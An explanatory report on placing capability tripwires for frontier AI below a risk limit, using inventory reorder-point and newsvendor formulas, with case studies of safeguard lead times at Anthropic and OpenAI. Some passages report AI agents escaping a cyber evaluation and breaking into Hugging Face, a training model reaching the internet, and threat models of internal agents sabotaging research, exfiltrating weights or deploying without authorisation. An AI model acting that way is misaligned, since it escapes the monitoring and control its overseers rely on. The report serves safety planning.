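# Setting capability tripwires for frontier AI from the time safeguards take to implement

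## What a capability tripwire is and which decisions it governs

A capability tripwire is a level of measured ability at which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model must take a specific action. The developer sets both the level and the action in advance. Depending on the level, the developer might have to start work on a safeguard, hold back a release or stop training. The idea dates from 2023 and applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, counted twelve developers with published safety policies and found capability thresholds in nine of the policies.

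In the first half of 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran into the problem that tripwires address. It had tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model was well below that level of capability, but it had improved somewhat at stand-in tasks for biological weapons work. Given the pace of progress, Anthropic expected future models to approach or cross that level soon. It therefore decided to protect its next frontier model without waiting for proof that the model needed protection.

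Building those protections took a lot of work, as Holden Karnofsky, who advised on it inside the company, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Engineers had to fit classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse) into the systems that serve customers, and make them run smoothly and cheaply enough to leave on. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions, and worked with partners who offer the models on other platforms to get the same checks running there. A developer cannot do all this between a worrying test result and a launch the following week. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, similarly says that weapons and advanced cyber risks may take "significant resources and lead-time" to address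 before deployment.

OpenAI was in a similar position that June. It expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biological weapons but could not say exactly when, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

### Evaluations, mitigations and decisions

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including things it would normally refuse to do. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Karnofsky ranked possible tests for biological weapons by cost and realism. The ideal experiment would give determined people with no expertise a moderate amount of time and money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group who had everything except the model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can approximate it with a harmless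 pathogen that presents similar laboratory difficulties, but this is still slow and expensive. Most evaluations in 2024 were much simpler, often sets of questions about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through the work, so a model that does badly on them probably lacks the dangerous capability, but doing well isn't enough to show that a model has it.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model to perform well, because it may do better with other prompts, further training or extra tools. Testing that draws out less capability than the model has is called under-elicitation.

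A mitigation is a measure that lowers the risk from a capability, such as a misuse classifier, access for vetted customers only, or stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which anyone would need to run a copy). The mitigation lead time is the time from the decision to act until the measure works.

A capability tripwire governs decisions about external release, use inside the company, and further training. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which introduced the idea, ties each decision to a mitigation in a worked example on biological weapons. A developer that cannot stop users, including its own staff, from getting help with a weapon should not deploy the model. A developer that cannot stop outsiders from stealing the weights should secure them as far as possible and not develop further models with such capabilities until its security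 is good enough.

That second rule also applies during training because holding a model can be dangerous before its release. A thief who copies the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and run the model elsewhere, where the classifiers on the developer's service don't apply.

Developers have taken up these rules unevenly. In its 2025 comparison of twelve policies, METR found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 also covers internal use, requiring large developers to describe how they review their risk assessments when they decide to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally".

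### The limit and the triggers below it

Three levels on a line of rising capability describe the basic arrangement:

```
lower capability                                     higher capability

-----|------------------|------------------|-------------|------->
  current         early-warning          hard          limit
   model              level            trigger
```

The limit is the capability level at which deploying a model, or even holding it, would be unacceptable without further safeguards. It depends on the protections a developer already has. Once new safeguards work, the developer can handle more capable models, so the next limit is higher.

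The early-warning level is far enough below the limit to give the developer time to build the missing safeguards before a model reaches the limit. When a model crosses the early-warning level, the developer must start work on those safeguards but can continue development and deployment. The hard trigger is closer to the limit, and once a model reaches this trigger, the developer must restrict or stop deployment or development unless the safeguards are in place.

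Suppose the classifiers in the biological case take six months to build. A developer whose only trigger was at the limit would not start building them until they were already needed. It would then have to go six months without a release or run an unacceptable risk for that time. The early-warning level lets the developer start building them early enough to avoid that choice. The hard trigger covers cases where the work runs late or capability rises faster than expected.

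Each trigger has a safety buffer, which is the distance between the trigger and the limit. Part of any buffer is lost because developers test at intervals, so a model can cross a trigger just after one round of testing and keep improving until the next. The evaluation interval is the time, or the growth in computing effort, between two rounds. Overshoot is how far capability passes a trigger before anyone detects the crossing.

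A wide buffer can also cause false alarms, in which a developer crosses a trigger, spends heavily on safeguards or holds back a useful product, and then finds that its models never approach the limit. METR worried about this in 2023, and doubted whether anyone could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms.

### Scales for measuring the distance

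Describing capabilities in terms of distance assumes that they can be measured on a scale. METR (2024) argued for measuring dangerous capabilities with a continuous, evenly spaced metric because a developer could then state its safety buffer in that metric's units and forecast when it would need its mitigations. A developer can do neither with a test that returns only "pass" or "fail".

Effective compute is one candidate. It is the amount of computation that would have been needed to train a model to the same capability with older algorithms. If a developer triples the computation in a training run and also adopts a method that needs only half as much for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold. Developers have used this scale to schedule tests, as Anthropic did when it committed to evaluating its models at every fourfold increase. Its drawback is that it measures what goes into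 a model rather than what the model can do, so a fourfold increase may add a great deal to one dangerous skill and very little to another.

The other scale, the time horizon, measures a model's performance. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It makes sense to count in multiples on both scales, so that a move from one hour to two is as large a step as a move from eight hours to sixteen. Neither scale measures skill at making weapons, so a developer that places a trigger on one of them has to argue separately that the dangerous capability rises along with it.

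A capability threshold marks what a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. It is easy to confuse with compute and risk thresholds. A compute threshold marks how much computation went into training, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A risk threshold marks the likelihood and size of the harm, as when aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in developers' policies, and the Frontier Model Forum regards them as a workable compromise while nobody can estimate the risk reliably.

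### If-then commitments

Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original proposal, presents a general form of it in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, where he calls it an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if necessary. Part of the appeal was political, because people who expect dangerous models soon would expect the commitment to produce safeguards soon, while people who think the danger is remote would expect it to require little beyond testing.

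Karnofsky's example of the "if" involves a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model that could advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 per cent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon would have what he calls a tripwire capability. This capability is the limit, and the warning signs belong at lower levels of capability.

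By then, companies had published several such thresholds with little explanation of how they had chosen them. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed five criteria. There should be a plausible account of how a widely deployed model with the capability would add to the dangers society already faces. The potential damage should be very high, meaning a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. This excludes some real harms, such as fraud. A model that was very good at fraud might cause early incidents, but banks might respond by spending more on detection before the losses grew too large. The capability should also be one that might emerge relatively soon, and its description should be specific enough to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest relevant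 tests that could practically be run.

The remaining criterion, which bears on where to put a trigger, is that keeping the risk low should require challenging mitigations. If a quick and cheap measure would do, the developer can adopt it as soon as the risk seems plausible and doesn't need a tripwire. Karnofsky's examples of challenging mitigations are safeguards that users cannot bypass through prompting, security that protects model weights from determined thieves, and a credible plan for dealing with models that seek power for themselves. All of them may take long preparation, and some may need research breakthroughs, so a long lead time is part of the reason for having a tripwire.

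He used these criteria to choose six candidate tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyber operations, one for persuasion and one for the automation of AI research. He presents them as a sketch and concedes that the case for very high damage is probably weaker for the cyber tripwires than for some of the others. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI.

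The scheme is most demanding just before a model reaches the limit. In the primer, Karnofsky holds that a developer without the right mitigations should not deploy or even store a model with the tripwire capability, and that this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. The case for pausing is hard to reject if one accepts the rule against storage. A developer learns what a model can do by training it, at least in part, so one that trains first and checks afterwards may end up with weights it had promised not to hold.

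Karnofsky has since argued against making this a unilateral promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that some rivals would treat one company's pause as an opportunity, and he defends Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to delay models as needed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports another argument for the change: reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly mitigations or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare the threshold reached. Karnofsky also now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". Anthropic switched on its stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

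These are serious objections to the hard trigger. They apply much less to the early-warning level, since a developer that will never pause alone still has to decide when to start building safeguards. Karnofsky himself believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's refusals) without a policy very like the old one.

The primer suggests that a developer leave a buffer by acting when tests show the capability to be "relatively near, as opposed to clearly present", but it doesn't specify how large the buffer should be. "Relatively near" could mean a month of progress or two years of it. A trigger too close to the limit leaves no time to build the safeguard, and one too far below it produces false alarms. How far below the limit should each trigger be, given how long the safeguards take and how fast capability is rising?

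## Calculating a trigger level from the time a response takes

A shop running low on an item has much the same problem as a developer nearing a limit. It has to reorder before the shelf is empty, because customers keep buying while the delivery is on its way. In inventory theory, the stock level at which the shop should order is called the reorder point. Bricker explains in *Reorder Point* that it equals the sales the shop expects while it waits for the delivery, plus a safety stock in case sales run high or the delivery comes late.

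A developer's equivalent of stock is the gap between its best model's capability and the limit. Capability progress shrinks this gap, and new safeguards widen it again by raising the limit.

### Allowing for the time between tests

Willems (2001), in *Inventory Basics*, describes a bottle maker that uses plastic for 200 bottles a day and waits five working days for a delivery. If the firm monitored its stock continuously, it could reorder when it had enough plastic left for 1,000 bottles. But it counts its stock only every ten working days, so what it has after ordering at one count must last fifteen days, until the delivery that follows the next count. It therefore needs enough for 3,000 bottles. Willems adds a safety stock of about 85 for unusually high demand.

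*Basics of Inventory Management* gives the general principle that a firm's stock in hand and on order must cover demand until the order placed at the next review arrives. Xu's *Base stock policies for periodic review inventory systems* describes a version closer to a tripwire, in which the firm checks its stock at regular intervals and orders only if the stock is below a fixed threshold.

A developer that tests its models at intervals can reason in the same way. After each round of testing, it can start its response or leave the matter until the next round. Leaving it is safe only if capability will stay below the limit until a response begun after the next round has taken effect. That takes one evaluation interval, plus the time to decide, plus the time to implement the decision. The trigger must be far enough below the limit to allow for growth over all of that time:

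```
trigger = limit − growth rate × (evaluation interval
                                 + decision time
                                 + implementation time) − margin
```

This formula expresses capability as the number of times the time horizon has doubled from one hour. A time horizon of one hour counts as 0, two hours as 1, four hours as 2, and so on up to 32 hours as 5. Lowering a trigger by one doubling halves its time horizon.

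The same formula gives both triggers. For the early-warning level, the implementation time is the time needed to build the missing safeguards. For the hard trigger, it is only the time needed to restrict access, withdraw a model or halt a training run. These steps are usually much quicker than building safeguards, so the hard trigger can be much closer to the limit.

### A worked example

Suppose the limit is a time horizon of 32 hours, a figure invented to make the arithmetic easy and not an estimate of where danger begins. Suppose also that the time horizon doubles every four months, and that the developer tests every three months, takes one month to decide and needs eight months to build its safeguards.

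The warning level then has to allow for 3 + 1 + 8 = 12 months, in which capability doubles three times. Halving 32 hours three times gives a warning level of 4 hours. If the developer needs four months in all to detect the crossing, decide and stop, capability doubles once in that time, so the hard trigger is at 16 hours.

The evaluation interval accounts for three of the four months in the hard trigger's buffer. Monthly testing would halve that buffer and raise the trigger to about 23 hours, but it would shorten the warning level's buffer by only a sixth.

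Leaving out the other terms makes a large difference. Google DeepMind's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes alert thresholds meant to flag when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next risk assessment. Taken literally, this allows for the time between evaluations but leaves no time to decide on a response or build safeguards. In the example, this would set the alert at 19 hours instead of 4.

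Using these two levels together can also force a developer to stop even when everything goes to plan. Suppose its models pass 4 hours just after a test. The developer finds out in month three, decides in month four and finishes the safeguards in month twelve, just as capability reaches 32 hours. But capability passes the hard trigger of 16 hours in month eight. The developer learns this from the test in month nine and has to stop in month ten, two months before its safeguards are ready. It could avoid this by measuring the twelve months down from the hard trigger instead of the limit, which would put the warning level at 2 hours. Adding a margin for uncertainty has a similar effect.

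### The margin

If a model crosses the 4-hour level just after a test, the developer has only about an even chance of finishing the safeguards in time. The margin allows for the possibility that growth may be faster than expected or the safeguards may take longer.

Let r be the average growth rate, here 0.25 doublings a month, σ the typical deviation of a month's growth from that average, and L the expected total time in months. If σ is 0.2 doublings, growth will be within 0.2 doublings of the average in about two months out of three. Over a longer period, fast and slow months partly cancel out. If the months are independent, their variances (the squares of their typical deviations) add, so total growth over L months has a variance of Lσ² and a typical deviation of σ√L. Over twelve months this is about 0.7 doublings, compared with 2.4 if every month deviated by 0.2 in the same direction.

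The total time is also uncertain, with a typical deviation of s months. Capability grows by r doublings a month, so a delay of s months adds rs doublings. When s is three months, this is 0.75 doublings.

Bricker combines the two as follows. If the total time were exactly t months, growth over it would have an average of rt and a variance of tσ². Averaging that variance over all the possible values of t gives Lσ². But the average growth rt also changes with t, which adds a further variance of r²s². The margin is a chosen number of typical deviations, z, of the combined uncertainty:

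```
margin = z × √(Lσ² + r²s²)
```

If growth over the total time is normally distributed, a z of 1.645 gives a 95 per cent chance that capability will stay below the limit until the response is complete.

For the warning level, L is 12 and s is 3. The square root is 1.02 and the margin is 1.68 doublings, which lowers the trigger from 4 hours to about 1.2. For the hard trigger, L is 4 and s is only 0.5, because a developer can predict how long it will take to stop much better than how long it will take to build. The margin is 0.69 doublings, which lowers the trigger from 16 hours to about 9.9. These values of σ and s are invented, like the limit.

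The two triggers are now three doublings apart, or twelve months of growth at the average rate. A developer that keeps to its schedule will therefore have its safeguards ready about when its models reach the hard trigger, and won't have to stop.

The 95 per cent chance of finishing in time applies to the worst case, in which a model crosses the level just after a test. If the model crosses just before a test, the developer has three more months and that chance is above 99 per cent.

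Uncertainty accounts for more than a third of the warning level's buffer, so a developer can gain a lot by making its schedule more reliable. Reducing s from three months to two would raise the warning level from 1.2 hours to about 1.5. Building the safeguards in seven months instead of eight would raise it by almost the same amount.

The normal distribution is a weak point in this calculation because real delivery times tend to have a long tail. A delivery can arrive very late, but it can't arrive before the shop orders it. Chopra, Reinhardt and Dada (2003), in *The Effect of Lead Time Uncertainty On Safety Stocks*, tested the formula on an item with average sales of 20 a day and deliveries that took ten days on average, with a typical deviation of five days and a long tail of late arrivals. For a 95 per cent chance of not running out, the formula gave a safety stock of 182 units, but the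 exact answer was 218, about a fifth more. For a 60 per cent chance, the formula gave 28 units when 20 would have been enough.

The formula is therefore likely to give too small a margin when a developer chooses a high probability of being in time, because engineering projects also overrun by more than they finish early. If the shortfall were again a fifth, the warning level in the example would be about 1 hour instead of 1.2 hours.

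The margin also leaves out some errors. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises it, developers should quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in their evaluations and the risk that safeguards will fail. The formula accounts for neither, so using it means assuming that the tests are accurate and that the safeguards work once built.

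### Choosing z

A larger z makes late safeguards less likely and false alarms more likely. The right value depends on what each mistake costs.

Inventory theory treats this choice as the newsvendor problem, in which a newsvendor has to decide how many papers to buy without knowing how many people will want one. In Bilkent University's *Stochastic Inventory I* (2020), the cost of buying one paper too few is the profit on a lost sale, and the cost of buying one too many is the price the vendor paid minus whatever the leftover paper sells for. The best order is the one for which the probability of meeting all the demand equals the cost of buying one too few divided by the sum of the two costs. The University of Athens' *Notes on the Newsvendor Model* call this fraction the "critical ratio".

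To see why the same fraction applies to a trigger, imagine lowering the trigger by one small step. Let F be the probability that the existing buffer is wide enough. With probability 1 − F it is too narrow, and the extra step reduces the time that the developer spends without safeguards. With probability F it is already wide enough, and the extra step only makes the developer pay for safeguards sooner than it had to. Lowering the trigger is worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

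```
(1 − F) × cost of lateness = F × cost of earliness

F = cost of lateness / (cost of lateness + cost of earliness)
```

If lateness costs 19 times as much as earliness, F is 19/20, or 95 per cent. The example's triggers change with the cost ratio as follows:

| Cost of lateness to cost of earliness | Chance of being in time | z | Early-warning level | Hard trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 | 4 hours | 16 hours |
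| 4 to 1 | 80% | 0.84 | 2.2 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 19 to 1 | 95% | 1.645 | 1.2 hours | 9.9 hours |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 2.33 | 46 minutes | 8.1 hours |

Suppose each month without safeguards carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion. Being a month late then has an expected cost of $100 million. If having the safeguards a month too early costs a developer about $5 million, a ratio of 19 to 1 would suit it. If being early also delayed a product worth $100 million a month, the ratio would be about 1 to 1 and the developer would need no margin. Karnofsky counts such delays to useful applications among the costs that a mitigation has to justify, and considers this a high bar.

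The result also depends on whose losses the calculation includes. The developer pays for early safeguards, but most of the damage from late ones would fall on other people. A developer that counts only its own losses will choose a smaller z than the public would want.

The newsvendor calculation also assumes that harm is proportional to the shortfall. That seems reasonable if each month without safeguards gives attackers another month to try. The assumption fits less well if a single theft of the weights does all the damage, because then being a week late may be nearly as bad as being six months late.

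For a similar reason, the probability of having no gap in safeguards is a better target for a tripwire than the share of demand met from stock, which many businesses use to measure success. In one of Bricker's examples, a shop meets 99 per cent of its demand and still runs out in 18 per cent of its order cycles. The shop can tolerate this because it loses only a few sales each time. A developer that had adequate safeguards for 99 per cent of the year might still lose its weights in the remaining four days.

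### Solving for growth or lead time

Developers often fix a trigger first, because a certain test is available or a certain level is easy to describe. The rule can then be solved the other way, to find out what the trigger can cope with. Without a margin:

```
fastest tolerable growth     = (limit − trigger) / total time

longest tolerable total time = (limit − trigger) / growth rate
```

Suppose the developer in the example had set its warning level at 8 hours, two doublings below the limit. If its full response takes twelve months, it will finish in time only if capability doubles no faster than every six months. If capability doubles every four months, the developer has eight months before capability reaches the limit. Testing and deciding take four of those, which leaves four months for work that takes eight.

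Without a margin, the 4-hour level was just sufficient if capability doubled every four months. For a 95 per cent chance of having the safeguards ready in time, with σ and s unchanged, it is sufficient only if capability doubles no faster than about every seven months. At the original growth rate, the developer would have about six months in all, which leaves two for building the safeguards.

These figures are useful because growth rates change after a developer has written its policy. Google DeepMind says, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, that it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress suggests its safety buffer is "no longer adequate". Calculating the fastest tolerable growth in advance would make this check definite. When measured growth exceeds that figure, the developer has to lower the trigger, test more often or build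 its safeguards faster.

The lead-time version is a planning tool. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Karnofsky imagines a company that expects models with a tripwire capability in a certain number of years and uses that estimate to decide how many people should work on safeguards. He cites Anthropic's statement that its security and other safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing their work before the models that needed it arrived.

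A developer that does this calculation for the first time may find that it is already too late to have safeguards ready before its models reach the limit. If its best model has just tested at 16 hours, the limit is four months away at the average growth rate, while deciding and building will take nine. Lowering the warning level won't help. Unless the developer can build the safeguards faster, it will have to hold its models below the limit for about five months until they are ready.

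### Whether a release can simply wait

One could object that trigger levels are unnecessary because a developer could train each model, test it thoroughly and withhold it until the safeguards are ready, however long that takes. The developer would lose money while it waited, but nobody could use the model to get help with a weapon during that time.

This is correct where release is the only dangerous step. A developer can start building classifiers after the final test without endangering anyone if it keeps its weights secure, doesn't use the new model internally for anything risky, and is willing to delay release. The warning level is then a business decision, in which the developer can weigh the cost of starting early against the cost of launching late.

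But an unreleased model can also be dangerous. METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers or win over human supporters while only the company was using them. Some of this could happen during training, before any pre-deployment test. METR points out that developers of nuclear technology and researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

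The risk of theft also begins before release, so Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) ties capability thresholds to what a developer needs to "safely possess or deploy the model". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise recommends basing security policy on demonstrations of capability, and concludes that evaluators need trusted access to models before deployment.

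The current size of the internal risk is an open question, and METR has begun trying to measure it. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026), a red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, spent three weeks inside Anthropic. The red-teamer had to imagine being an evil version of Claude and work out how to launch an unauthorised AI deployment within the company without getting caught.

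Holding back the next release also doesn't address models already in use. A model may be below the limit when the developer tests it and rise towards it later, as people learn to get more out of it. Karnofsky gives this as one reason nobody can fully rule out a tripwire capability. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can restrict access or add classifiers, and the buffer has to cover the time this takes. But it can't recall published weights if the model crosses a trigger later, so it has to allow for later gains when it decides whether to publish them.

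A developer that promises to wait may not keep its promise. In the example, a developer that starts building safeguards only at the limit has to hold its model back for nine months. If its rivals keep to the same growth rate, their best models will by then have time horizons almost five times as long. Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary commitments to keep companies away from large commercial opportunities in the long run. His primer suggests an escape clause, under which a company may drop its commitments if a rival that doesn't follow them is close to building a more capable model. A developer that starts building safeguards at the warning level might have to wait only a few weeks, and a promise to do that is much easier to believe.

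People who trust developers to wait and think unreleased models are fairly harmless will see little need for an early-warning level. Such a level is easier to justify for weight security and the control of internal agents than for misuse classifiers on a hosted model. A developer could therefore reasonably set a lower warning level for weight security than for classifiers, even if the two safeguards took equally long to build.

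### The five premises

The calculation gives a definite number, but the number is right only if five premises hold.

1. **The developer knows the limit.** *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) classes capability thresholds as a type of risk acceptance criterion, so someone has to judge how much risk is acceptable and how much of it a given capability brings. If the true limit in the example is 16 hours instead of 32, both triggers are twice as high as they should be, and the margin doesn't cover this error. Google DeepMind's researchers also find it hard to anticipate which mitigations will suit capabilities far beyond today's, and expect developers to revise their thresholds repeatedly.

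2. **The developer can measure capability against the limit.** If a test draws out only half of a model's true time horizon, the developer is one doubling, or four months, closer to the limit than it thinks. Tests can also run out. Karnofsky notes that once a model does well on his limit evals, there is no practical way left to find out whether it has the dangerous capability. He would then have the developer act as though it may well have it.

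3. **The developer can put a bound on growth over the lead time.** The margin allows for fast and slow months around a known average. If the average itself is wrong, the error builds up over the whole period. With a doubling every three months instead of four, capability would double four times in the twelve months, not three.

4. **The developer knows the lead time.** It needs a realistic estimate of how long the safeguards will take, and of how far that estimate might be out. Safeguards that depend on unsolved research may have no estimate worth using.

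5. **The developer acts when a model crosses a trigger.** The EU's Code of Practice requires measurable, capability-based risk tiers that the developer has defined in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this keeps developers from changing their tolerance for risk just before a deployment decision. It doesn't ensure that they will pay for the safeguards or stop a training run when the time comes.

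The fourth premise is the easiest to check because developers have already built some of these safeguards and recorded how long the work took.

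## How long safeguards for frontier models take to put in place

The worked example used an invented figure of eight months for building safeguards. Real lead times range from seconds to years. OpenAI can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop it, while protecting model weights against a determined state would probably take more than two years.

### The stages of a response

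A full response has five stages. The developer tests the model, decides what to do, builds the safeguard, checks that it works and rolls it out everywhere the model runs.

Testing tends to slow down when time is short. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) warns that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold. Quick tests stop being informative then, and slower ones can take longer than a generation of models. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Competition can also shorten the time allowed for testing. OpenAI gave its testers six months for GPT-4 but later only days for some models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which cites the Financial Times.

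Checking a safeguard can also show that it needs more work. Outside auditors suggested important improvements to Anthropic's first design for its new security controls, and people the company paid to attack its classifiers found a few jailbreaks that it then had to fix.

A developer that completes each stage before starting the next needs the sum of all five times, but some stages can overlap. Anthropic tested its new classifiers on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by offering rewards to outsiders who could get past them, so it could check the classifiers before launching the model they were meant for. A developer can also build classifiers and secure its weights at the same time. If the security work takes eight months and the classifiers take five, the implementation time is eight months, and building the classifiers faster would not shorten it.

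Other steps have to happen in order. A classifier has to be built before anyone can attack it, and the last capability tests need a nearly finished model.

### Stopping a workload

Stopping a job is the fastest response, if someone notices the problem and agrees to act. In September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet by exploiting a misconfiguration in the domain name system (which translates web addresses). OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. The training job should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped and shut it down by hand around two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

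*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November. Every research job gets an identity number. Before a model produces any output for a job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. The software stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, so a job can continue for up to 35 seconds after someone orders a stop. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request.

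Those 35 seconds cover only the last step. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the clock starts when Control Room receives the instruction, and that OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor the number of false alerts that led it to intervene. For the earlier steps, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes to raise an alert after its monitoring detects something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. The whole sequence should therefore take about an hour, but in September it took more than two.

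OpenAI also tested the improved monitoring by replaying its records of a July incident, in which its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but it was not a hard test because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring in response to the same incident.

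Capability grows very little in an hour, so stopping faster hardly changes where a developer should set its hard trigger. Stopping quickly is still valuable because an agent already doing something dangerous can cause a lot of damage in an afternoon.

Restarting training takes far longer than stopping it. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's account of OpenAI's November safety statement. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

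### Restricting access while the safeguards catch up

A developer can also keep a model running but restrict who can use it or what they can use it for. Withdrawing permission is quick, but building what the developer needs before restoring it is slow. OpenAI did both in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach its High level in a dangerous capability, and also during development for models that reach its Critical level. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

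| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Launched the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity |
| After the July incident | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer |
| 1 September | Named Astra as its first Critical model |
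| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

OpenAI made its first decision quickly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) refers to test results from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached the night before. OpenAI then took 25 days to confirm that Astra was Critical. Without waiting for that confirmation, it began moving Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access, stronger encryption and more monitoring, and paused any internal Astra work that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

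On 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Monitoring alone used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold when OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

The 27 days between the first announcement and the release understate how long it takes to build safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards that OpenAI had been strengthening with each launch since February: training the model to refuse, classifiers that block misuse, and later checks that identify abusive accounts. For its previous model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI had added detectors that read a model's internal activity. It had also started to harden its research systems after the July incident, before it had any finding about Astra.

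For Astra, OpenAI mainly added better refusal training, stricter treatment of high-risk accounts and monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model itself. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer starting without safeguards should plan for closer to the seven months since February than to 27 days, and even that excludes the work OpenAI did before its first High model.

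Restricting access to some capabilities also shortened the wait for a release. OpenAI at first gave Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later, so it could release the public version before it was ready to offer those capabilities widely.

### Building classifiers: the ASL-3 case

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. They guard against the misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and against the theft of model weights. How long they took to put in place depends on the starting date used.

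Anthropic defined the standard in the first version of its safety policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. In October 2024, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), its teams were building the misuse safeguards, and many of the planned security measures were already in place. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the company decided to use them on its next frontier model.

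Each starting point gives a different warning level for the invented limit of 32 hours, with capability doubling every four months. These figures allow only for the time to activation, with no testing time, decision time or margin:

| Counting from | Time to activation | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| The first definition of the standard | 20 months | 1 hour |
| The report of safeguards under construction | 7 months | 9.5 hours |
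| The decision to use them on the next model | about 3 months | 19 hours |

The three-month figure is misleading for anyone starting from scratch, because the classifier research was already well advanced. The 20-month figure probably overstates the work, because it includes research, competing priorities and periods when the need seemed distant. Both figures measure calendar time. A team that did little else would need less than 20 months, but these dates don't show how much less. The nearest thing to a staffing figure is that 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related roles when it activated the standard.

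The trigger formula needs the calendar time that safeguards take, because capability keeps growing while staff work on other things. But if the policy drove this work, as Karnofsky believes, a tripwire may shorten the lead time it is meant to allow for.

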